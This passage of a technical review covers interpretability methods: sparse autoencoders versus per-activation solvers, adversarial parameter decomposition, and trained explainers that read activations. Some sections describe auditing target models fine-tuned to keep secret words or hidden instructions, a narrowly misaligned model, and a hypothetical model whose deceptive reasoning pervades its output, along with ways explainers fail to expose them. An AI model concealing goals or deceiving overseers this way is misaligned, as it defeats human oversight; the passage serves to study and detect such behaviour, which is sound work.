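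*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) found a similar benefit with a much more compact dictionary, in which each direction has only a few non-zero entries. On the language model Qwen2.5-3B, a dictionary with seven non-zero entries per direction needed 293 times fewer learned values than a full dictionary and kept 84% of the model performance that the full one preserved. When compact and full dictionaries had the same number of learned values, part of the remaining difference came from the encoder rather than the directions. Of the solvers Mendoza-Smith tried in place of the encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit improved reconstruction most.

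A solver should reconstruct activations better than a sparse autoencoder does, since reconstruction error is part of the loss it minimizes. To test whether it also recovers the right concepts, researchers need data whose concepts they already know.

### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated such data and added a harder test, in which the training set contained every concept but left out certain combinations. They call this a compositional shift. In the running example, an SAE might train on French legal texts and legal questions and then have to explain a French question.

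A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations, can fail this test even if it was perfect in training. Suppose the probe has to detect whether "French" is stronger than 0.5. One linear rule does this perfectly for French legal texts and legal questions. But "question" points partly away from "French", so on a French question the same rule fires only if "French" exceeds "question" by more than 0.5. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the rule is right 62.5% of the time, and all its errors are missed detections. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the same kind of one-sided failure and say the threshold might matter for safety.

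A solver with the true dictionary avoids this difficulty because it uses nothing from the training set. In experiments with up to 10,000 concepts, a simple classifier reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations using codes from FISTA with the true dictionary (the "oracle"). The activations therefore contain enough information, but nobody has the true dictionary of a real model.

They then tested whether SAEs only needed more data. The test used 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary scored about 0.5 with 100 training examples and about 0.98 with 1,000. Ordinary and Top-K SAEs leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. JumpReLU SAEs, which set coefficients below a learned threshold to zero, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training data increased.

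A larger encoder didn't solve the problem either. In a test with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. Its codes for familiar combinations became almost perfect, but its codes for the new combination were completely wrong. It assigned every activation with the new combination to a combination it had seen in training. In the running example, it would describe a French question as a French legal text or a legal question. The extra capacity reduced the amortization gap on the training distribution but didn't give the encoder a general method for finding sparse codes.

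The encoder might be the cause of these results, so the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and changed only how they computed the codes.

| Dictionary | Method for computing the code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From an SAE | The SAE's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| From an SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | about the same |
| From an SAE | FISTA, starting from the encoder's code | about the same |
| From sparse coding | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |

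Replacing the encoder hardly helped. The two versions of FISTA gave matching results after 100 iterations because the problem is convex, so it has no local optima to get stuck in. Starting from the encoder's output can save time but can't change the final answer.

One objection is that FISTA used a sparsity penalty 1,000 times larger than the SAEs had used in training. The researchers therefore tried a wide range of penalties. With 5,000 concepts and the best penalty, FISTA raised one SAE's score from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the oracle reached about 0.95. Solving for each activation improved the score, but much less than a better dictionary would have.

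Top-K SAEs were an exception. In the experiments on dictionary quality, their directions at 100 concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones (1 means the same direction). Their codes scored about 0.87 on new combinations without any solver. That is hard to reconcile with their score of 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, which also used 100 concepts. Results for this variant seem to depend heavily on the setup.

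At 5,000 concepts, both sparse coding and SAEs failed to learn the dictionary, with cosine similarities between about 0.2 and 0.35. An ordinary SAE activated about 120 features when 10 concepts were present, and only about one of them was right. But these experiments used 5,000 training examples, so each concept appeared about ten times on average. In the smaller experiment, sparse coding needed about 100 appearances per concept to reach its best score. Lack of data may explain much of the failure, but the researchers varied the amount of data only for 100 concepts.

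### Results on a real language model

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, with dictionaries of 16,384 directions. They trained a simple classifier on each method's codes for eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography.

| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from sparse coding with its own dictionary | 95.79% |
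| Codes from a Top-K SAE | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by between 0.31 and 2.24 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six of them. On the smaller model Pythia-70M, sparse coding led by only 0.17 points, with 92.38% against 92.21% for both the SAE and the raw activations.

This shows that solving for each activation is feasible with a dictionary of realistic size. It doesn't show which part of the method helped, because sparse coding and the SAE differed in both their dictionaries and how they computed codes. It also doesn't test new combinations of concepts, since the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. The researchers know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural language. Sparse codes did only slightly better than raw activations, so there is little reason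 to use them for classification alone. Their main attraction is that a person may be able to interpret the individual coefficients, but these tasks don't measure interpretability.

### How a weak encoder can damage the dictionary

An SAE can fail in two ways that a single score doesn't distinguish. Its encoder may compute a poor code for a good dictionary, which a solver can correct afterward. Or a poor encoder may cause training to produce a bad dictionary, which replacing the encoder after training can't fix.

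Suppose an SAE with the simplest encoder trains on many French legal texts with the same strengths as in the running example. The encoder outputs a coefficient only for "French", so "French" alone has to reconstruct the activation (0.75, 0.43). Training can reduce the error by rotating the "French" direction toward "legal". After a 30-degree rotation, the direction points at the activation, and a coefficient of 0.87 reconstructs it perfectly.

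If a solver replaces the encoder, it returns the same single coefficient. The reconstruction is exact and no other code has a lower penalty, so the amortization gap is essentially zero. But the dictionary no longer has a direction for "French", only one for this mixture of "French" and "legal", so it would give misleading results on a French question.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in variational autoencoders, where better inference helped mainly during training. Better inference can help SAEs in the same way because training updates the dictionary along with the encoder, even though the target model that the dictionary describes is fixed.

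The best evidence that weak encoders harm dictionaries comes from O'Neill and colleagues, because their SAE and deeper encoder used the same type of decoder and differed mainly in the encoder. When the methods had to learn everything, the deeper encoder's dictionary matched the true directions about 10% better than the SAE's. The comparison between SAEs and sparse coding by Barin-Pacela and colleagues also suggests that weak encoders harm dictionaries, but it changes the training procedure as well.

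The Top-K results show that a one-layer encoder doesn't always ruin the dictionary. Forcing the encoder to use the right number of coefficients may prevent much of the damage. An SAE's dictionary can also be a useful starting point for sparse coding. Starting from a Top-K dictionary, sparse coding improved from a score of 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates. Starting from a random dictionary, it took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94, though the final scores were the same. Using the SAE's dictionary would therefore save computation. Sparse coding was about as fast as an SAE for up to 1,000 concepts, but it took up to 6,000 seconds in the largest synthetic experiments.

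### Training with the solver inside

If the encoder's weakness harms the dictionary, the obvious remedy is to train the dictionary with a better solver. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with MP-SAE, an SAE whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps. Gradients flow through all the steps during training, so the dictionary adapts to the codes that matching pursuit produces.

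A sparse autoencoder that selects directions one at a time combines features of amortized and per-instance methods. Training still fits the dictionary to many activations, but computing a code takes a short search that depends on the activation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that after each step the residual is at right angles to the direction just selected. The search therefore scores a similar direction only on what the earlier one left unexplained. An ordinary encoder scores all directions at once, so it can count the same part of the activation toward two similar directions.

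Matching pursuit selects directions one at a time, which suits concepts that form a hierarchy. If "animal" and "dog" have overlapping directions, it can first select the broad concept and then use the residual to select the specific one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduces MP-SAE for this case.

But Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that matching pursuit can't remove a direction from the code once it has selected it, and that any error in the direction's coefficient affects every later step. FISTA can add a concept in one iteration and drop it in another. Matching pursuit also has to take its steps in order, which makes it harder to run efficiently on graphics processors. LISTA avoids both problems, but it has many more weights to learn and could fail on unfamiliar combinations, as other trained encoders do. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest training the dictionary with an SAE or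 LISTA and then computing the final codes with FISTA.

### When the objective splits concepts apart

Even an exact solver with a well-trained dictionary is limited by its objective. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) examines a flaw in the objective when SAEs explain image models. These models divide an image into patches and produce an activation for each. The features that SAEs learn from these activations often have holes. For example, a feature for grass may be active on some patches of a lawn while other features explain the patches next to them.

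The SAE's loss is a sum over patches, with no term connecting one patch's code to another's. Shuffling the patches therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and a code that covers a lawn evenly has no advantage over an equally sparse one that covers it in pieces. Sparse coding minimizes the same kind of sum, so closing the amortization gap would give each patch its best code separately, but nothing in the loss would make neighboring patches' codes consistent.

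The proposed alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighboring patches alone, then uses the patch itself to explain what remains. The loss penalizes differences between the smooth codes of neighbors and similarities between their local codes. Spatial-SAE is still amortized, but its objective is different and its encoder receives more information.

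On synthetic images with known concepts, Mencattini and colleagues compared the two types of SAE in 300 matched runs for each of four ways of enforcing sparsity. In every Top-K run, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better but reconstructed the activations worse. To separate the effects of the new loss and the new two-part encoder, they also trained the encoder without the spatial terms in the loss. Adding these terms raised the F1 score for identifying active concepts by up to 6.9 points.

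The next experiment used activations from DINOv2, an image model, on photographs with human labels for every region. For Top-K SAEs, the F1 score of the best feature for each class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. A measure of how consistently codes follow the labeled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The second result is partly circular, because the loss favors similar codes for neighboring patches. The first is more informative, but human labels show only what is in the photograph, and the network may divide the photograph up differently.

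The reconstruction error rose mostly in fine detail that changes from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy is acceptable because, at a fixed number of active coefficients, a dictionary can reconstruct activations better by mixing concepts in a single direction. For example, the rotated "French" direction reconstructs French legal texts with one coefficient, while the true dictionary needs two.

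## Learned importance in parameter decomposition

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations a network computes, whereas parameter decomposition describes the weights that compute them. It splits the weights into simple parts that sum to the original weights, and trains the parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. This requires a way to tell which parts an input needs. The earliest method estimated this from gradients on each input. Later methods train a second network, an amortized explainer, to predict it.

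### Splitting the weights

A weight matrix W turns an activation x into Wx. The simplest part of a matrix has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, and its effect on x is

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

The part measures how far x points along v and adds that amount of u to the layer's output. If x is at right angles to v, the part adds nothing, so deleting it would not change the layer's output for that input. A decomposition approximates W by a sum of such parts. There can be more parts than W has rows or columns, so a layer that holds concepts in superposition can have a part for each concept.

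*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three aims for a decomposition. The parts should add up to the network's weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. Without the last aim, the whole network could count as a single part.

The parts in a parameter decomposition must add up to the original weights, however many parts there are. This removes a freedom that SAEs have, since a larger SAE dictionary can split a broad concept into ever narrower ones. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested this on a toy network with a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle. Their method split the matrix into two parts and left the spare ones close to zero.

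### From gradients to a trained function

Braun and colleagues estimated each part's importance on an input from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in that part. They kept a fixed number of parts with the highest estimates, ran the network with only those parts, and trained the parts to reproduce the original output.

The effect of slightly changing a part can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Suppose a total of 3 comes entirely from one part, and the layer outputs that total capped at 1. A small change to the part doesn't affect the output, so the part's estimated importance is zero, but removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0.

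The gradient method also required researchers to choose the number of parts in advance. In one toy network, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions. The method divided the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey later found 50 parts that all act together as one block, and they attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen number of parts.

Braun and colleagues had suggested learning a mask for each input instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey trained a function to predict the masks. They define a part's causal importance, g, by how much of it can be removed. If g is 0, removing any amount of the part leaves the output unchanged, and if g is 1, the whole part has to stay. Nobody can test every combination of removals, so they trained a tiny network for each part that predicts g from a single number, v · x. During training, they multiply each part by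 a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, while a part with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The masked network has to reproduce the original output, and a penalty pushes every g toward zero. If the prediction for a part is too low, random masks will sometimes remove something the network needs, and the loss will rise.

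This method recovered the known parts of every toy network the researchers tried, including some where the gradient method had failed. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended it to small transformers and recovered a known two-step circuit for copying. They caution that their evidence of faithfulness comes largely from ablations, and that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

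### Parts that cancel

Random masks seldom do as much damage as masks chosen to be damaging. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore also train on damaging masks found by an optimizer. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

Suppose a network's score for some word is 2 + 5a − 5b, where a and b are the masks on parts A and B.

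| Part A | Part B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 2 |
| Removed | Removed | 2 |
| Kept | Removed | 7 |
| Removed | Kept | −3 |

Suppose removing part A or part B alone changes the score by 5, but removing both leaves it at 2 because their effects cancel. A method that tests only the removal of all the "unimportant" parts together can give both A and B an importance of zero, which makes the explanation two parts shorter. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same under every combination of masks on the unimportant parts, so A and B both count as important.

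An adversarial search finds the damaging combination by gradient ascent. If it starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is initially 2.5. Raising a or lowering b increases the error, so repeated steps move a to 1 and b to 0, where the score is 7.

Random masks would also expose this pair, with an average squared error of about 4.2. They are less sensitive when many parts cancel. Suppose we replace A with 50 parts that contribute +0.1 each, and B with 50 that contribute −0.1 each. The shifts from a random mask now mostly cancel, so a typical mask changes the score by only about 0.3. Keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones still changes it by 5.

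### The VPD losses step by step

Each training step of VPD works as follows:

1. The target model processes a batch of texts. The causal importance function reads its activations and outputs a g for every part at every word position.
2. The stochastic reconstruction loss applies random masks to a random selection of weight matrices and measures the KL divergence between the original output and the masked one.
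3. The adversarial reconstruction loss measures the same divergence after gradient ascent has adjusted r to make it larger.
4. The importance minimality loss adds up gᵖ over all parts and positions.
5. The frequency minimality loss adds s log₂(1 + s) for each part, where s is the sum of that part's gᵖ over the batch.
6. A final loss penalizes the squared difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its parts.
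7. Gradient descent updates the parts and the causal importance function together.

The reconstruction losses penalize values of g that are too low, and the minimality losses penalize values that are too high. The exponent p in the minimality losses falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the penalty on a g of 0.01 from 0.0001 to 0.16, which pushes small values to exactly zero.

The frequency loss is included because Bushnaq and colleagues sometimes observed one part doing two unrelated jobs. A part that is fully important at 8 positions adds 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4 to the loss. Two parts that are each fully important at 4 positions add 18.6 in total, so the loss favors splitting the jobs between two parts.

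Whatever remains of a matrix after subtracting its parts counts as unimportant by definition. The masks can remove this remainder too, so it can't contribute to the network's output in ways the explanation leaves out.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. An average word position needed 205 of them.

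The causal importance function is an eight-layer transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it explains. It reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position, including later layers and later words.

The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 with only the important parts, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Removing the other parts completely therefore did more harm than random masking, even though erasure relies on complete removal as its test. VPD doesn't train on complete removal. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding it to the training loss would trivially produce an almost perfect score on that test, but that the score wouldn't show that the parts captured more of the model's computation.

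The adversarial test gave the worst results. The optimizer could change only the masks on parts whose g was below 1.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the masked model gave that word a probability of 44%. At 25.3, the probability would be about one in 100 billion. Masking certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore still destroy the output.

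### Why complete robustness may be too strict

The hundred small parts in the earlier example could also belong to a network that works normally. In superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little interference, some positive and some negative, and most of it cancels. An unrestricted adversary could change the output by keeping only the positive interference. To prevent this, an explanation would have to list all these unused circuits, which Bushnaq and colleagues would rather count as unimportant.

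They separate such noise from real flaws by looking for damage that carries over to other texts. If A and B cancel on many texts, keeping A and removing B does damage on all of them. A mask tuned to the noise on one text has much less effect on another. If the hundred small contributions had random signs on the next text, the mask that changed the score by 5 would typically change it by about 0.7.

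In the evaluation, one setting of r must therefore work for every text in a batch. In training, the settings carry over from batch to batch, with three updates on each. Sharing settings across examples regularizes the attack but leaves the explanation free to fit each text.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a practical reason. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the parts that are important only in biology texts. The edited model should behave normally on other texts, and a mask chosen for this purpose is very unlikely to match the noise on another text. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations people will actually perform, though they admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much that is. They also concede that the idle circuits have some influence, so an explanation that omits them is only mostly faithful.

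The collapse at 160 steps may not be due to noise. The attack had to use the same settings on 128 texts, which limits how closely it could fit any one of them, although it could adjust tens of thousands of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues list the result as a limitation and suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

### Importance optimized for one prompt

The causal importance function has to identify every part that matters for the model's full output. To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues optimize the importance values directly on one prompt. They freeze the parts, start from the trained function's values and take 2,000 or more gradient steps. The procedure is therefore semi-amortized in the broad sense.

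In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched for a small set of parts that kept this probability high. One search used random and adversarial masks. Another used the importance values as masks, so a part with g = 0 was removed. The table shows the probability of "her" when they tested each set under different masks.

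| Masks used in the test | 150 parts, from the adversarial search | 6 parts, from the removal search |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part explanation easily passed the first two tests but completely failed the third. A search using only random masks kept 14 parts and did no better, since adversarial masks again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

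With only six parts, the model is more confident than the original, much as the question-answering model of Feng and colleagues became more confident when its question was cut to "did". Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts favor "her" but can't suppress the pathways that favor other words. This failure doesn't show when those pathways are removed. The loss also contributes because it rewards a high probability for "her" instead of one that matches 0.586, which is probably why the larger set reaches 1.000 as well.

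The six parts are still informative. They correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the set of 150. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost". The six parts also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". As with erasure, they show what would have been enough for the prediction.

The two sets differ in size partly because the penalty on importance was 1.0 in the removal search and 0.09 in the adversarial one. The penalties were closer for the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to close the bracket. They were 0.1 and 0.05, and the searches kept 14 and 158 parts, respectively.

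In the bracket case, removing the output of layer 1's attention after "v" from the intact model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly relied on that layer. Removing the same parts from the set of 158 reduced the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks. With the importance values as masks, the probability stayed near 1, as if the layer didn't matter.

The adversarial searches are limited too, because both they and the tests of their results used only four steps of gradient ascent. A longer attack might break the larger sets, since even the short one reduced "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. With a single prompt, the attack can't share its settings across texts. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the attack adjust only the parts that the trained function had marked as important on that prompt, and gave the rest random masks.

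These experiments don't measure the amortization gap of the causal importance function. At an average of 205 parts per position, the function would mark about 600 parts over the three words up to "lost", while the adversarial search kept 150. But the search had to preserve only one word's probability, and the function has to preserve the full output at every position. The search also couldn't restore parts that the function had wrongly scored at zero. To measure the gap, researchers would have to optimize every part's importance on individual texts, using the same full-output loss that trained the function.

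### A stricter objective with either solver

The searches on "princess" and the bracket were all per-instance optimizations that started from the same trained function and used the same frozen parts. They differed mainly in which masks the explanation had to work under. A search can therefore avoid an explanation that depends on everything else being removed, even if no explainer is shared across examples.

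The six-vote ballot shows how this affects hindsight bias. With four yes-votes and two no-votes, erasure keeps one yes-vote. If the answer must stay "yes" whichever of the other votes are removed, the smallest set is three yes-votes, because an adversary can remove the fourth and leave both no-votes. If the exact margin must stay the same, the explanation must include all six votes, since removing any omitted vote would change the margin.

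The stricter rule also gives the right explanation for the ballot with a chair. Suppose the chair votes yes and the other five votes split three to two in favor. The chair's vote alone guarantees the answer under every mask on the others, so the smallest explanation is the one vote the model used. A shared gate without look-ahead would keep all six votes. VPD's causal importance function has full look-ahead, so any protection it has against hindsight bias must come from something else, most likely the masks.

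Sharing doesn't provide the same protection. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a degenerate decomposition in which each training text has its own part, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is important only there. One more part, which is never important, makes the parts sum to the original weights. A large enough causal importance function could pick the right part for every training text, and that part alone would reproduce the model's output. The decomposition would then be a lookup table in which the choice of part encodes the answer, as in the encoding failures of trained selectors. However, masks that switch on other texts' parts would ruin its output.

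A control run left out the adversarial loss and kept all other settings the same. It shared its causal importance function across texts in the same way, but it did much worse when masks removed most of the unimportant material. This comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than the DiffMask and GraphMask tests isolated the effect of sharing.

Even a stricter objective needs a penalty on size, because an explanation that keeps every part is robust to any attack. The number of parts in a robust explanation therefore depends on how heavily the researcher penalizes each part.

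### Unstable parts and circuits that are always on

Five VPD training runs that differed only in their random seeds produced noticeably different parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28. The separate u and v vectors were more similar, at 0.48 and 0.52. Transcoders, relatives of SAEs trained to imitate a layer's computation, reached 0.81 with their usual training loss but did no better than VPD's vectors when trained on the final output. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a list of "needed" parts is only one of several possible descriptions, and readers can't tell from a single run which of its features would recur in another.

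Editing a part and checking the prediction gives evidence that doesn't depend on masks. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the u vector of one part that responds to the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. The researchers say they picked this case because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons.

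A reader of the forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised the more basic objection that VPD looks for parts that matter at only a few word positions, while the most important circuits may be active at many. The reader's example was a model whose deceptive reasoning ran through much of its output. One of the developers replied that VPD can find parts that are nearly always in use. Two of these, important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, direct the model's attention to the preceding words. The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every text. In theory, VPD should be able to separate circuits that are active at only a fraction of positions, because separating them lowers the training loss, but the developer did not know whether the current method could do this in practice.

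## Trained explainers that describe activations in words

Someone still has to work out what each direction in a sparse code, or each part of a weight matrix, means. Researchers can train a language model to do some of this work by taking another model's activations as input and answering questions about them in ordinary sentences. This kind of amortized explainer is unusually large because it is typically a complete copy of the target model with some extra trained weights. An explainer for a 70-billion-parameter model would then have at least 70 billion parameters.

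### Questions about a hidden instruction

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, set the pattern. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a commercial language model writes an instruction that gives the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate, along with questions about the attribute and their answers. The target model processes the text, and researchers record its activations h. The explainer receives h and a question q, and training minimizes

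−log p(a | h, q)

where a is the known answer. For "What is the assistant's tone?" it might be "Formal and professional".

Researchers can compute this loss only because they wrote the instruction. For a new activation, nobody has the right answer, so there is no loss to minimize, and researchers can neither run a per-instance search nor refine the explainer's output. Every answer relies on the explainer generalizing from its training pairs.

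Sharing the explainer across examples does little to prevent bad answers here. If most assistants in the training data are formal, the explainer can lower its average loss by answering "formal" without using the activation. A large language model can also use its general knowledge to make much better guesses than that.

### Decoding without training

*Patchscopes* (2024) is a framework for reading activations that can work without training. Researchers replace a placeholder token in a new prompt with an activation, and the model's ordinary weights turn it into text. This uses neither a search nor a trained explainer, so it is neither per-instance nor amortized in the strict sense.

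The inserted activation is out of distribution for the layers that receive it, which normally process something else at that point. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that an untrained copy of a model produced nonsense when an activation replaced a word's vector. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers inserted averaged activations from scientific documents into a small language model, and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. The model answered one prompt by saying that the document was empty, but gave some information about the document's topic in response to a differently worded prompt.

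### A million training examples

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a broader mixture than LatentQA had used.

| Training task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Predict the words before or after the activations | 600,000 |
| Answer yes-or-no questions ("Is this sentiment positive?") | 336,000 |
| Answer LatentQA's questions about an instruction | 64,000 |

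The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder per activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v is added to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer v came from. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

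The main tests used target models that the researchers had fine-tuned to hold some secret, but the oracles had been trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning.

| Held-out test | Activation Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word the target only hints at | 21% | 4% (best earlier method that reads internals) |
| State a hidden instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier method that reads internals) |
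| Recall facts about invented people | about 14% | about 5% (the same models, untrained) |
| Find what a narrowly misaligned model trained on | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 (earlier method) |

The secret word and the hidden instruction are two of three secret-keeping tasks. In the third, the oracle had to name the gender the target assumed its user to have. It was right 97% of the time, though only two answers were possible. Methods that only prompt the target model outperformed the oracle on one of the three tasks. The hidden instruction is a less clean test than the secret word because the target's prompt contains the instruction in encoded form.

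The 14% is for open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, with no clear gain from the broader training mixture. These figures are hard to judge because the facts may be barely present in the activations. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy, but yes-or-no versions with only about 55%.

Both the variety and the amount of training data helped. With 400,000 examples each, a mixture that included word prediction did better on most tests than one without it, and the full million examples did better still. But the choice of input can matter as much. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions scored 4.4% on the secret word when given the whole sequence and 21.6% when given a single well-chosen activation, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tune that choice.

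### Answers that don't need the activation

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty. In an example from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the problem was about ice cubes in a frying pan, but the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. A plausible answer that isn't based on the target model's computation is harder to catch than an obvious error like this one.

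Suppose an oracle receives a target model's activations on the review "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful" and outputs that the target classifies the review as positive. The oracle may have decoded the target's classification from the activations. It may instead have recovered the word "wonderful" from them and classified the review itself, which researchers call text inversion. Or it may have based its answer on the question alone. If the target had misclassified the review, only the first method would reveal the error.

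In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for the last two possibilities. They started with an existing benchmark in which the explainer has to complete facts such as the currency of the United States. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama | Ministral |
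|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained explainer did no better on average than a model that had only the text. Patchscopes did worse, even though it produced one output for each layer that received the activation and was marked correct if any output contained the answer. With one source layer and one output, its average accuracy was about 0.1.

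Li and colleagues then trained a separate network on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama that received only the reconstructed text also averaged 0.64. Reconstructing the input could therefore account for the trained explainer's whole score, although this doesn't prove that the explainer works that way.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

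To rule out text inversion, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people. The explainer had never encountered these people, and the input contained a name but none of the facts. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the name, so someone with an Egyptian name might come from Egypt. A second version shuffled the facts among the people, and a third used invented people with invented attributes. The figures below are averages over six attributes.

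| Facts the target model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explainers' accuracy collapsed when the name was no longer a clue to the facts. When they received activations from the model that had learned shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones.

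Low scores could still mean that the activations don't contain the facts. The reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers taught the explainer about the invented people and used a target model that knew nothing about them, so a faithful explainer should have had nothing to report. The explainer trained on LatentQA nevertheless averaged 0.27. When both models had learned about the people, it averaged 0.24, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. (Each attribute had at most ten possible values in the version built for this comparison, so chance probably accounts for part of both scores.)

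Karvonen and colleagues obtained their 14% on their own reconstruction of the shuffled version, where stereotypes don't help. This is modest evidence that broader training teaches the explainer to read some information from the activations. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge.

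### Withholding and swapping activations

The easiest control is to withhold the activation. If the explainer gives the same answer without it, the answer came from the question or from the explainer's weights. Keeping the question but substituting an activation from another text is slightly more informative, because the input still looks normal. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of this second test, which keeps a list of candidate phrases fixed and checks whether their ranking changes when the activation does.

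Neither control detects text inversion. If a negative review replaces the positive one, the explainer's answer will change whether it recovers the review's words or the target's judgment of them. Detecting inversion requires a capable text-only baseline or facts that exist only in the target's weights.

An explainer can also fail to report something that the activation does contain. According to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles fine-tuned on a concept could no longer name it, though they usually remained confident. A linear classifier could still find the concept inside the fine-tuned oracles, and disabling some of their middle and later layers restored the answer. So when an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

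### Hiding the question from part of the explainer

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) splits the explainer into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the activations and keeps 16 of 32,768 learned concepts for each word. The decoder, a full language model, answers a question using only those concepts. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer, but the decoder can still guess.

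They trained the encoder and decoder on 72 million tokens of web text, with the decoder predicting the words that followed the passage the encoder had read. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about 78 attributes that the target model might assume its user has, holding out gender and age for testing. On these two attributes, the decoder matched a LatentQA-style explainer that received the full activations. A version with a frozen sparse autoencoder as its encoder did poorly.

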